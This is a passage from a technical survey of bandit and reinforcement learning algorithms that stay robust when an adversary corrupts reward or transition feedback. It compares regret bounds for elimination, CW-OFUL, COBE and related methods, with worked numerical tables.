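Wang and colleagues' other method runs about log₂T copies of the elimination algorithm that stops after T/K pulls. The copies are set up for budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A master bandit algorithm treats the copies as its arms and chooses one to play in each round. It should learn to favour the copy with the smallest sufficient budget, which is less than 2C.

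How much this search increases the regret bound depends on the master algorithm. CORRAL, a master algorithm from 2017, squares the unknown factor in a copy's √T bound. The copies therefore need a bound that depends on √C, so that squaring √(KC) gives KC and the total is of order KC√T. Exp3.P, a variant of Exp3, does not square the factor but worsens the dependence on T, for a total of order √(KC)·T^(2/3). Both bounds are for pseudo-regret.

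Because the master draws copies at random, it may matter whether the adversary sees the draw before choosing its corruption. A reduction called COBE also removes the need to know the budget under a weak adversary, but *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that COBE requires the adversary to fix its corruption before the master draws a copy. Wang and colleagues obtain their bounds by applying a general model-selection theorem to the copies, and give no separate argument for an adversary who recognizes the plays of a rarely drawn copy and corrupts only those.

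The table compares the bounds for ten arms and a billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A dash means the bound is at least the number of rounds.

| C | Learner knows C | Phased elimination | Copies with CORRAL | Copies with Exp3.P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 316,000 | 3.2 million |
| 100 | 101,000 | 200,000 | 32 million | 32 million |
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 10 million | 316 million | 100 million |
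| 10,000 | 200,000 | – | – | 316 million |
| 100,000 | 1.1 million | – | – | – |

Among the algorithms that do not know C, phased elimination has the smallest bound until C reaches about 4,600, after which Exp3.P's is smaller. For a fixed number of arms, this crossover grows as T^(4/9). Phased elimination's bound stops being sublinear when C reaches √T, whereas Exp3.P's remains sublinear until C reaches the order of T^(2/3). The KC√T bound is never the best of the three, because KC² is smaller when C is below √T and neither is informative above √T. KC√T does match a lower bound for multiplicative guarantees that contain √T.

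### Tests against one attack

The published version of Wang and colleagues' paper includes simulations with ten arms, whose mean rewards fall from 0.9 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. Each run has 200,000 rounds, and the attacker's budget is 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000. The attacker uses a strategy that Jun and co-authors designed in 2018 against upper-confidence-bound algorithms. The attacker picks a suboptimal arm at random and lowers the rewards of the others so that the learner prefers that arm.

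Among the algorithms that take the corruption budget as an input, the paper reports sublinear regret for elimination with widened intervals and its stopped versions. Standard methods and an algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues did poorly under attack. Without corruption, the stopped versions did worst of all because they keep playing several slightly inferior arms until the end.

The claim of sublinear regret is hard to accept at the largest budget, C = 9,000, given the published elimination rule. The rule cannot drop an arm with gap Δ until that arm has had more than about C/Δ pulls. For the worst arm that is 20,000 pulls, exactly what each of the ten arms gets when they share the 200,000 rounds equally. As written, the algorithm would therefore play all ten arms equally for the whole run and have a regret of about 45,000, unless the simulations used narrower intervals.

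When the budget was unknown, phased elimination did better on clean data than a fixed guess of √(T/K) for the budget. The multi-layer race had sublinear regret on clean data, performed poorly at a budget of 6,000 and failed at 9,000. At 9,000, only the model-selection algorithms kept their regret sublinear. Phased elimination also kept its regret sublinear in a further test where the best arm led by 0.2. The theory does not predict these successes, because every unknown-budget bound in the table above exceeds 200,000 at these settings once C is 3,000. The results cover only one attack, which was designed for a different kind of learner.

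### The separation between weak and strong adversaries

With a known budget, the corruption term is of order C∞ against a weak adversary and KC against a strong one. In the lower-bound example, the factor K comes from the difference between the two measures of corruption. The strong adversary plans to zero the good arm whenever the learner plays it, for KC/(2ε) rounds. Only the rounds in which the learner plays that arm count toward its corruption, which totals at most C. If every round counted, as it does for a weak adversary, the total would be KC/2.

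The difference is larger when the budget is unknown. Against a weak adversary, Hu and Chen combine regret of order (log T)² on clean data with a corruption term of order C∞. No algorithm can achieve anything similar against a strong adversary, because if an algorithm's regret on clean data is a power of log T, a strong adversary with a budget of the same order can make its regret linear in T.

The best additive guarantee that keeps √T regret on clean data has a C² term where the weak model has C∞. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the strong-adversary guarantee therefore becomes vacuous at a corruption budget of about 1,000, and the weak-adversary guarantee at about a million. Accepting more regret on clean data raises the budget a strong adversary needs, as Exp3.P's bound shows.

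### Rewards that are adversarial before the corruption

Yang and colleagues drop the assumption that each arm has a fixed reward distribution. In their model, an opponent picks all the rewards in advance, and an attacker with budget C then changes the reward of the arm the learner plays. For any ε below 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2+2ε) can force regret of order T^(1−ε) on Exp3 and on any algorithm that otherwise has regret of order √T on every two-armed problem.

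Their algorithm, ExpRb, knows C and adds a bonus to some of Exp3's observations. For each arm it keeps a record q, which starts at 1 and tracks the lowest probability at which the learner has played that arm. When the learner plays the arm at a probability p below q, the algorithm raises the observed reward by

C(1 − p/q), or by 1 if that is smaller,

and lowers q to p, or to (1 − 1/C)q if that is higher.

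Exp3 divides every observation by p, which turns the bonus into C(1/p − 1/q). These bonuses telescope, so by the time the probability has fallen to p they have added at least C(1/p − 1) to the arm's estimated total. The adversary can have lowered that total by at most C/p, so the bonuses offset all but C of that loss. The learner gives a bonus only when the probability reaches a new low, which limits how much it overrates arms the adversary has not attacked. The regret, as Di and Gu state it, is of order √(KT log K) + KC log T.

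The bonuses add unnecessary regret if the attacker uses less than the assumed budget, and are too small to offset the corruption if it uses more. Yang and colleagues left open whether a learner that knows an attacker exists, but not its budget, could achieve sublinear regret. For arms with fixed reward distributions, Wang and colleagues' bounds imply that it can, up to a budget of order T^(2/3).

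Di and Gu's algorithm of October 2026 also needs to know the corruption budget. It handles rewards that are linear in an arm's features, which includes K separate arms as a special case. In that case, its regret bound matches ExpRb's up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds with high probability in each run, even if the opponent adapts the rewards to the learner's past choices, whereas Yang and colleagues bound the expected regret against rewards chosen in advance.

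## Linear and contextual bandits: weighting observations by uncertainty

A news site with thousands of articles cannot show each one often enough to learn its click rate separately. A linear bandit describes each action by a list x of d numbers, called features, such as an article's topic and length. The expected reward is xᵀθ, a weighted sum of the features. The weights θ are unknown but the same for all actions, so the learner can use rewards from some actions to learn about others it has never played. A bandit with K separate arms is the special case in which each arm has its own feature.

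In a contextual bandit, the available actions change from round to round, for instance because the features also describe the visitor. Regret therefore compares the learner with the best action available in each round instead of a single fixed action. Without corruption, the best possible regret is of order d√T, however many actions there are. With ten features (d = 10) and a million rounds (T = 1,000,000), that is 10,000, while the regret with 10,000 separate arms would be on the order of 100,000. Below, x and θ have length at most 1, and the adversary is strong unless otherwise stated.

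### Ridge regression and optimism

The standard algorithm is OFUL, which Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors published in 2011. It estimates θ by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus λ times the squared length of the estimate. The solution is

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ_s x_s r_s, with V = λI + Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. V records how much the learner has explored each direction of the feature space. The uncertainty of an action is

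u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

which is about 1/√n if the learner has played x n times and nothing similar. The error of the whole estimate is

E = √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ)),

and the predicted reward of any action x is wrong by at most E·u(x).

On clean data, E stays below a limit β of order √d with high probability. OFUL plays the action x that maximizes xᵀθ̂ + βu(x), the highest plausible reward for x. This value can be large because the estimated reward is high or because the learner knows little about the action, so OFUL needs no separate exploration schedule.

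### The damage from one false reward

Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has played one direction 10,000 times and a perpendicular one only once. Corrupting a single reward by 1 shifts the estimated weight by about 0.0001 in the first direction and by 0.5 in the second. In general, corrupting the reward of action x by c increases E by at most |c|·u(x). A strong adversary can therefore save its corruption for the rounds in which the learner tries something new.

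The obvious fix is to widen β. If each unit of corruption can add a constant to E, β must grow by an amount of order C, which adds regret of order C√(dT). A sharper analysis, which Liu and colleagues trace to work on slightly misspecified models, reduces this to √(dCT) if no single change exceeds 1. With d = 10, C = 1,000 and a million rounds, the two terms are about 3.2 million and 100,000. Both grow with √T, so the same corruption adds more regret in a longer run. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) shows that even unmodified LinUCB, a close relative of OFUL, keeps sublinear regret as long as the corruption grows more slowly than √T.

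### Robust phased elimination

Bogunovic and colleagues removed the factor √T for a fixed, finite set of actions. Their algorithm works in epochs governed by a number m that doubles each time. In each epoch it does the following:

1. It computes an experimental design, a set of proportions for playing the surviving actions that makes the uncertainty of every one of them at most √(2d/m). Only about d actions, up to a small factor, need to appear in the design.
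2. It plays the actions in those proportions, but gives each action in the design at least about m/d rounds.
3. It averages the rewards of each action, estimates θ from this epoch's averages alone, and drops every action whose predicted reward trails the best by more than a threshold.

The minimum number of plays stops the adversary from concentrating its budget on an action with very few observations. If all C units fall on one action with m/d plays, its average shifts by dC/m. Regression can magnify this by another √d when it predicts the other actions, so the threshold has to allow for d^{3/2}C/m. Surviving actions can be worse than the best by about that much, and the next epoch has on the order of m rounds, so each epoch loses about d^{3/2}C. With K actions the total is of order

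√(dT log K) + d^{3/2}C,

up to logarithms. A version that does not know C uses shrinking guesses and loses a further C².

Bogunovic and colleagues tested that version, with some practical changes, on 50 actions with five features over 40,000 rounds. The budget was 150, and the attack began when the algorithm's guess fell below it. Averaged over ten runs, robust elimination did about as well as LinUCB and Thompson sampling. In the worst two runs, however, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling kept growing at a constant rate, while that of robust elimination levelled off. The published constants are too cautious for runs of this length. With five features and C = 150, the threshold of the version that knows C stays above 2, the largest possible difference between two rewards, until m reaches about 350,000.

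Elimination also needs to play the same action many times, which is impossible when every visitor brings a new set of actions.

### Confidence weights

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, solved the contextual problem by changing one line of OFUL. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, gives the observation in round t the weight

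w_t = min(1, α/u_t),

where u_t is the uncertainty of the chosen action at that moment and α is a threshold. The regression then uses V = λI + Σ_s w_s x_s x_sᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ_s w_s x_s r_s. A reward from a familiar direction counts in full, and one from an unfamiliar direction counts for less. The weight does not depend on the reward, so an adversary gains nothing by making its false rewards look plausible.

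The proof has three steps. The first bounds the error of the estimate. Each observed reward is x_sᵀθ + η_s + c_s, where η_s is honest noise and c_s is corruption, and therefore

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹(Σ_s w_s x_s η_s + Σ_s w_s x_s c_s − λθ).

The noise adds at most order √d to E, as in OFUL, because the weights never exceed 1. The last term adds at most √λ. A false amount c_s adds at most |c_s|·w_s times the current uncertainty of x_s. Uncertainty only falls as data accumulate, so this is at most |c_s|·w_s·u_s, which is at most α|c_s| because of how the weight is chosen. All the corruption adds at most αC, so β = √d + αC is a valid limit, ignoring constants and logarithms.

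The second step bounds the loss in a single round. If E is below β, the optimistic value of every action is at least its true expected reward. The chosen action has the highest optimistic value, and that value exceeds the action's true expected reward by at most 2βu_t, so the learner loses at most 2βu_t compared with the best available action.

The third step adds up the uncertainties. A standard result for ridge regression, the elliptical potential lemma, states that

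Σ_t min(1, w_t u_t²) ≤ 2dℓ, with ℓ = ln(1 + T/λ).

The learner cannot keep being surprised, because every play in an uncertain direction enlarges V there. For rounds with full weight, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a total uncertainty of at most √(2dℓT). For rounds with reduced weight, w_t = α/u_t, so u_t = w_t u_t²/α, and the total is at most 2dℓ/α. (Rounds where w_t u_t² exceeds 1 need separate treatment, which changes only constants.) Multiplying by β gives a regret of order

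(√d + αC)(√(dT) + d/α) = d√T + αC√(dT) + d^{3/2}/α + dC.

With α = √d/C, the corruption can shift the estimate by no more than the noise does. The second term becomes d√T, the third becomes dC, and the regret is of order

d√T + dC.

Both parts are the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for dC uses d orthogonal actions, which behave like d separate arms, and follows the same argument as the KC bound for strong adversaries.

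For d = 10 and C = 1,000, α is about 0.003. The first corrupted reward in a new direction shifts the estimate by 0.003 instead of 0.5, but uncorrupted rewards also count for less. After 10,000 plays in one direction, the uncertainty there is about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for unweighted regression. The allowance for corruption, αC·u, is about 2C/n after n plays. This is within a factor of two of the C/n that robust arm elimination adds to its intervals, although CW-OFUL never counts the plays of any action. Observations reach full weight after about 200,000 plays in the same direction.

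The explicit constants are large. With d = 10, λ = 1, noise of scale 1 and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound for a million clean rounds is about 480,000. With C = 1,000 it is about 3.1 million, more than the learner could lose. Over a billion rounds it is about 31 million, or 0.03 per round.

If all suboptimal actions are at least Δ worse than the best one, the regret of CW-OFUL is of order d²/Δ + dC.

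### When the budget is unknown

A learner that does not know C can run CW-OFUL with a guess. If the guess is √T, the regret is of order d√T when C is at most √T, but may be linear in T when C is larger. He et al. show that no algorithm with regret of order d√T on clean data can tolerate a much larger C. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is R, a corruption budget of order R/d is enough to make its regret linear.

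The argument is the same as for separate arms. The factor 1/d arises because the learner divides its exploratory plays among d − 1 worse actions, so at least one of them gets very few. In the proof, the learner settles on an action with reward 1/4, while the adversary makes a rarely played action with reward 3/8 appear to have reward 1/8. For d = 10, a million rounds and R = 10,000, this takes about 4,400 units of corruption and, with probability at least one half, causes regret of about 120,000.

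Against a weak adversary, He and colleagues combine CW-OFUL with the COBE reduction and get d√T + dC∞ without knowing the budget.

The published simulations cover earlier algorithms. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) compared several weighted versions of OFUL, averaging over ten trials. One of them, multi-level weighted OFUL, does not need to know the corruption budget, and the corruption term in its regret bound multiplies √T. On clean data it had higher regret than plain OFUL. At corruption levels of 180 or more, it beat OFUL and a greedy method by a large margin and did slightly worse than a version that knew the budget.

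### Contexts that explore by themselves

The lower bound for unknown budgets relies on a direction that the learner neglects. If the contexts vary enough at random, no such direction exists. Bogunovic and colleagues analyse a greedy learner that always plays the action with the highest estimated reward, with no bonus for uncertainty. They assume that every set of features includes random perturbations, so that even greedy choices spread over all directions. After t rounds V has grown to at least about λ₀t in every direction, where λ₀ measures the diversity. The whole corruption budget then shifts the estimate by at most C/(λ₀t), and summing over rounds gives a regret of order

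(√(dT) + C log T)/λ₀

up to logarithms. The learner does not need to know C.

In simulations with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and a corruption budget of C = 50, one attack reversed the sign of every expected reward until the budget ran out. Regret was still rising linearly at the end without perturbations, but was nearly flat with strong ones. In a second test, using MovieLens film ratings and a budget of 150, a random user rated films from a random selection of 30 in each of 20,000 rounds. The greedy method, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from the attacks, although the experimenters note that stronger attacks might exist.

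### Weak adversaries and the factor √d

Against a weak adversary, Liu and colleagues replace dC with √d·C∞. Their algorithm also eliminates actions in phases, but it draws each round's action at random from the design instead of playing each action a set number of times. If G is the average of xxᵀ over actions x drawn from the design, the best design satisfies aᵀG⁻¹a ≤ d for every surviving action a.

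In an epoch of m rounds, a false unit on the played action x shifts the predicted reward of a by |aᵀG⁻¹x|/m, which is at most d/m. A strong adversary can pick the rounds with the largest shift, so the threshold has to allow for dC/m. A weak adversary has to commit before the draw, so only the average of |aᵀG⁻¹x| over the design matters. By Cauchy–Schwarz, that average is at most √(aᵀG⁻¹a), or √d, and an allowance of √d·C∞/m is enough. With either threshold, the surviving actions add the corresponding corruption term to the regret once per epoch, for a total of order

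d√T + dC or d√T + √d·C∞.

With d separate arms and a uniform design, the average is 1 instead of √d, because a false reward on one arm does not affect the estimates of the others. The extra √d is needed only when many actions have overlapping features.

Since C∞ equals C for a deterministic learner, Liu and colleagues deduce that every deterministic algorithm, including CW-OFUL and robust phased elimination run with a fixed order of play, must have regret of order dC∞. It is not known whether randomization helps when the action set changes each round. The best known upper bound in that setting is d√T + dC∞, and the lower bound is d√T + √d·C∞.

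Corruption bounds also help when the linear model is wrong mainly about bad actions. Suppose the model's error for each action is at most ρ times that action's gap. The total error on the played actions is then at most ρ times the regret. Counting this error as corruption, a regret bound of d√T + dC gives regret ≤ d√T + dρ·regret, ignoring constants. If ρ is below 1/(2d), the regret is at most 2d√T, which is the same order as with a correct model. Liu and colleagues also designed an algorithm that tolerates ρ up to order 1/√d, and they show that sublinear regret is impossible much above that.

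### Rewards that are adversarial before corruption

Algorithms for adversarial linear bandits, where an opponent picks a new vector θ_t in every round, are not automatically robust to corruption, for three reasons. First, θ_t has to affect all actions consistently. With the actions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), the third reward is always 0.7 times the sum of the other two, so no θ_t can lower the third reward and leave the others unchanged. An adversary who falsifies feedback can do this. Second, a strong adversary can wait to see which action the learner draws, whereas θ_t is fixed before the draw. Third, the learner's regret depends on the clean rewards, so a good score on the corrupted ones does not help it.

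Algorithms for this setting usually estimate θ_t by V_t⁻¹a_t r_t, where a_t is the action played, r_t is its reward and V_t is the average of aaᵀ under the learner's current distribution. With separate arms, this divides the observed reward by the probability of playing that arm. If corruption changes each action's reward by at most ε_t in round t, the expected estimate of an action u's reward is off by at most ε_t√(uᵀV_t⁻¹u).

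Liu and colleagues cancel this error with a bonus. They maintain a matrix B that is at least as large as every V_t⁻¹ so far, and enlarge it only as far as necessary. It does for directions what the record of the lowest probability does for arms in ExpRb. Let z = √(uᵀBu) at the end of the run. The errors on u add up to at most C∞z, and the bonuses on u add up to αz² for a parameter α. Whatever z is,

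C∞z − αz² ≤ C∞²/(4α).

The bonuses on the learner's own actions add about αd to the regret. With α of order C∞/√d, both terms are of order √d·C∞. The regret against a weak adversary is then d√T + √d·C∞, the same as when θ is fixed.

A strong adversary chooses which rounds to corrupt, so controlling the average error is no longer enough, and the learner must never play an action that is very unusual under its own distribution. Liu and colleagues draw from a distribution concentrated around its centre and reject extreme draws. To combine this with the bonus, they work with matrices of about d² entries instead of vectors of d entries, which increases the regret from keeping the distribution spread out. The resulting bound is √(d³T) + dC. With 100 features and a million rounds, d√T is 100,000, but the first term of this bound is a million. That equals the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees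 nothing.

Di and Gu closed this gap in October 2026 with an algorithm called CRW-FTRL. It gives each action a radius that never decreases, and these radii, not the inverse probabilities, determine how far one observed reward can shift the estimates. A rarely played action therefore no longer magnifies a false reward. In each round, the learner computes the radii and its probabilities together. The penalty in its follow-the-regularized-leader step weights the entropy of each action by its radius and includes a linear bonus, which offsets the error that corruption and noise can cause in the estimate for any action. For K actions the regret is of order

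√(dT log K) + dC

up to logarithms.

An infinite set of actions must be approximated by a fine grid. The regret bound depends on the number of actions K only through log K, so it becomes d√T + dC, the same rate as for fixed θ. But a grid with 1,000 points along each of ten dimensions has 10³⁰ actions, too many for a computer to handle one by one. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same rate. Liu and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm, but its regret is of order d³√T + d^{5/2}C. With ten features and a billion rounds, the first term is about 32 million, compared with 316,000 for d√T.

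### Clicks, curvature and the factor κ

Click probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, which a linear function of the features does not guarantee. A generalized linear model therefore applies a curve μ to the score xᵀθ to get the expected reward, μ(xᵀθ). For clicks, μ is usually the logistic function, whose slope at click probability p is p(1 − p). The curvature factor κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope that can occur. If click rates range from 2 to 50 per cent, the smallest slope is 0.0196 and κ is about 51.

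Corruption does more harm where the curve is flat. Corruption that raises an observed click rate from 2 to 3 per cent changes the estimated score by about 0.4. If the learner then uses the same weights for an advertisement with a click rate of 50 per cent, that error changes the predicted rate by about 10 percentage points.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* adapts the confidence weights to such models. It measures uncertainty with a matrix that counts each observation in proportion to the slope at that point. It also allows noise levels to differ between rounds, as when one click rate comes from 1,000 views and another from ten. With noise of a constant scale and a known budget, the regret is of order

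d√(Σ_t s_t) + d²κ + d(1 + κ)C,

where s_t is the slope at the best action in round t. Earlier corruption-robust methods had κ in the leading term as well. The best lower bound for the corruption term is dC, so it is unknown whether the factor κ is necessary. The update takes the same time in every round and needs only about d² stored numbers.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Ridge regression squares the errors, so a single uncorrupted but extreme reward can distort the estimate much as a corrupted one does. In 2025 Yu and co-authors handled corruption and heavy-tailed noise together, but their method requires noise with finite variance and solves an optimization problem over all past data in each round.

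Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, removed both limitations. They assume only that the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. They use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, to limit the influence of any single reward. Before applying it, they divide each error by a scale that grows with the uncertainty of the action. When corruption determines the scale, the observation's weight is about √d/(C·u_t), the same as in CW-OFUL. Each update uses only the newest observation, so the computation per update does not grow over time.

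With a constant noise scale and a known budget, the regret is of order

dT^{1/(1+ε)} + dT^{(1−ε)/(2(1+ε))}·C.

If the variance is finite, ε is 1 and the regret bound is the usual d√T + dC. If ε is ½, the first term is dT^{2/3}, and each unit of corruption adds T^{1/6} times as much to the bound as it does when ε is 1, which is a factor of ten over a million rounds.

The table gives each bound for ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The row for generalized linear rewards uses κ = 51 and a 50 per cent click rate for the best action.

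| Algorithm | Setting | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFUL with wider intervals | contexts, strong | d√T + √(dCT) | 110,000 |
| Bogunovic and colleagues, phased elimination | fixed actions, strong | √(dT log K) + d^{3/2}C | 35,000 |
| He and colleagues, CW-OFUL | contexts, strong | d√T + dC | 20,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, randomized elimination | fixed actions, weak | d√T + √d·C∞ | 13,000 |
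| Liu and colleagues, matrix bonus | adversarial rewards, weak | d√T + √d·C∞ | 13,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, concentrated sampling | adversarial rewards, strong | √(d³T) + dC | 42,000 |
| Di and Gu, CRW-FTRL on a grid | adversarial rewards, strong | d√T + dC | 20,000 |
| *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* | generalized linear, strong | d√(Σ_t s_t) + d²κ + d(1 + κ)C | 530,000 |
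| Tani and Futami, ε = ½ | heavy-tailed noise, strong | dT^{2/3} + dT^{1/6}C | 200,000 |

### Regression as a black box

Many systems predict rewards with models that have no simple matrix V, such as neural networks. In 2023 Ye and co-authors extended uncertainty weighting to general classes of nonlinear functions and to Markov decision processes, but each round of their bandit algorithm takes more computation as past data accumulates.

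*Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) instead uses a ready-made regression procedure, or oracle, that fits a reward function to a batch of data. The algorithm, OE2D, calls the oracle once per epoch on the previous epoch's data. For each visitor, it picks a probability distribution over actions that favours high predicted rewards but still covers the alternatives well enough for the next fit. Over T rounds, it needs on the order of log T oracle calls, about 20 for a million rounds, and only about log log T if T is known in advance. OE2D requires contexts to be drawn independently from one distribution, whereas CW-OFUL allows an adversary to choose them.

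Qin and Zhang show that their analysis also extends to corrupted rewards, which affect the learner only through the quality of the fit. Each fit uses only the previous epoch, so a false reward directly affects only the next epoch, much as in BARBAR. If epochs double in length, however, the last fit is used in about half of all rounds, so false rewards shortly before it have the longest effect.

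## Reinforcement learning, pairwise comparisons and side constraints

In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the immediate reward and the situation in which the learner acts next, whereas in a bandit problem it affects only the reward of its own round. The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process, with T episodes of H steps each. At every step the learner sees a state, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In a clinical trial, the state could be a patient's condition and the action a prescription. A policy assigns an action to each state and step, and regret measures how much less reward the learner collects than the best fixed policy would.

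An adversary can corrupt the rewards, the transitions between states, or both. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, give the example of patients who don't follow their prescriptions, so the learner sees the effects of a treatment it didn't choose.

Corrupted transitions are harder to handle than corrupted rewards. If only the rewards are adversarial, regret of order √T is possible over T episodes. If the transitions are arbitrary too, regret must be at least of order √(2^H·T), or T if that is smaller, where H is the number of steps per episode, according to a 2021 result cited in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023). With 20 steps per episode and a million episodes, that is already on the order of T. Useful guarantees therefore need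 a limit on how much the transitions can be corrupted.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and their co-authors measure corruption by k, the number of corrupted episodes, and let the adversary change anything within them. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure how much the adversary changes the Bellman operator. This operator takes a guess at the value of every state and returns, for each state and action, the reward plus the expected value of the next state. An episode's corruption is H times the largest change in this quantity over all states, actions and guesses between 0 and 1, and C∞ is the sum over episodes. Moving a probability of 0.1 from a next state worth 1 to one worth 0 therefore counts as much as changing the reward by 0.1.

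### From multiplying the regret to adding to it

Arm elimination works poorly in reinforcement learning. Lykouris, Simchowitz and their co-authors prove that choosing uniformly among the surviving actions can cause regret exponential in the episode length H. Suppose a task has two actions at each of 20 steps and gives a reward only if all 20 choices are right. Random play succeeds about once in a million episodes. Optimistic algorithms find the reward much sooner because they favour states with little data, but corrupted early data easily mislead them.

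The group's algorithm combines the two ideas. Like the multi-layer race, it has about log₂T layers, and layer ℓ learns from at most about a 2^−ℓ fraction of the episodes. Each layer plans optimistically, but only with actions that remain plausible in the next slower layer.

The slow layers also need data from the states that the fast layers visit, to correct the fast layers' mistakes there. Every episode therefore starts in the fastest layer, and at each step the learner may switch, with small probability, to a slower one. The episode's data go to the last layer used. Layer ℓ also computes a second estimate from the data of all episodes, with confidence intervals widened by about 2^ℓ/n after n visits, and uses the tighter of the two estimates.

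With S states and A actions, the regret is at most of order

(k + 1)(√(SAT) + SA(k + S)),

up to powers of H and logarithms. The factor k + 1 arises in the same way as in the multi-layer race. When the gaps between actions are large, a gap-dependent quantity that grows only logarithmically with T replaces the square root.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) removed the multiplication, but its corruption term is of order C∞² and its algorithm is too slow to run in practice. Wei and Luo's bound of the same year stays informative for larger budgets but multiplies a power of C∞ by T^{2/3}. Wei, Dann and Zimmert reached √T + C∞, which matches a lower bound, without knowing the budget. The table ignores constants, logarithms and the factors S, A and H, and counts each corrupted episode as one unit. A dash means that the bound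 exceeds a million, the number of episodes.

| Algorithm | Bound | C∞ = 100 | C∞ = 1,000 | C∞ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues | (1 + k)√T + k² | 111,000 | – | – |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | √T + C∞² | 11,000 | – | – |
| Wei and Luo | √T + C∞^{1/3}T^{2/3} | 47,000 | 101,000 | 465,000 |
| Wei, Dann and Zimmert | √T + C∞ | 1,100 | 2,000 | 101,000 |

### Choosing among budget guesses

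Wei, Dann and Zimmert start from any algorithm that works with a known budget. Their method, COBE, runs copies of it with different guesses and works as follows:

1. Let B be the smallest guess, initially about √T. Start copies for budgets of B, 2B, 4B and so on.
2. In each episode, draw one copy, with probabilities of about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A copy that plays an eighth of the episodes meets about an eighth of the corruption, so every copy has to prepare for only about B/2.
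3. Divide each copy's total reward by its probability, which estimates what it would have earned by playing every episode.
4. If a copy with a smaller guess trails one with a larger guess by more than its regret bound and chance allow, conclude that B is too small. Double B and restart.

Suppose T is a million and the true budget is 3,000. The first guess is 1,024, and its copy receives about 1,500 units of corruption but is built to tolerate only 512. The copy for 4,096 receives about 375, which is within its allowance. If the false data damage the first copy, its scaled reward falls behind and the test removes it; otherwise, keeping it does no harm.

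Until the test fires, no copy can be far behind the first copy whose guess is sufficient. The learner draws that copy with probability p of at least B/(4C∞). A copy that plays pT episodes has a regret of about √(pT). Scaling by 1/p gives √(T/p), which is at most 2√(C∞T/B). Since B is at least √T, this is at most 2√(C∞√T), and so at most C∞ + √T. The learner restarts at most about log T times, so the total regret has the same order. The argument holds only against a weak adversary.

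Comparing copies adds √T to the regret even when one policy is clearly best. A second algorithm, G-COBE, therefore identifies the policy that the copy with the lowest guess plays most often, then plays that policy most of the time and occasionally tests the alternatives. Its regret is of order C∞ plus the smaller of √T and 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies.

### Uncertainty weights without a matrix

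With too many states to list, a learner has to predict values with a function, often a nonlinear one. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extended the weights of CW-OFUL to this case. Let f̂ be the current fit and z a new state and action. Their uncertainty is

u(z) = max_f |f(z) − f̂(z)| / √(λ + Σ_s w_s(f(z_s) − f̂(z_s))²),

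where f ranges over the functions that the data have not ruled out. It is large if some function fits the past nearly as well as f̂ does but predicts something quite different for z. The weight is again min(1, α/u).

The proof has to limit how often the learner's predictions can be far off. For linear functions, this limit depends on the number of features. For more general functions, the number of features is replaced by the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of items in which no item's value can be predicted from the values of the earlier ones. The eluder dimension is about d for linear functions of d features and about d² for quadratic ones.

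Weighted data are harder to analyze with nonlinear function classes than with linear models. In a linear model, scaling a feature vector down gives another valid feature vector, so the proof carries over to weighted data. Nonlinear classes lack this property, so Ye, Xiong and their co-authors group the observations by uncertainty, which makes the weights within each group nearly equal, and they cancel.

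In a Markov decision process, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and fits each function to the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. A false transition then enters the regression just as a false reward does. For linear models with a known budget, the regret against a strong adversary is of order

H√(d³T) + HdC.

With ten features, ten steps and a million episodes, the first term of the regret bound is about 316,000, and each unit of corruption adds about 100. If the corruption budget is unknown, the learner can assume it is √T, but regret may be linear if the actual corruption is higher. Against a weak adversary, the learner can use COBE instead.

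These methods estimate values, whereas a model-based learner estimates transition probabilities, so the regression weights do not apply directly. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He and colleagues (2024) fit the model by weighted maximum likelihood, with weights based on how much the plausible models disagree about the next state. Their algorithm's regret is of order √T + C.

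### Adversarial losses with corrupted transitions

If the losses are arbitrary in every episode, C∞ is of order T and the bounds above guarantee nothing. Jin and his co-authors instead measure regret on the corrupted losses and transitions, and prove a bound of order √T + C_P, where C_P measures only the corruption of transitions. As with Hedge, this bound implies a clean regret bound of order √T + C∞, but the clean regret bound does not imply it.

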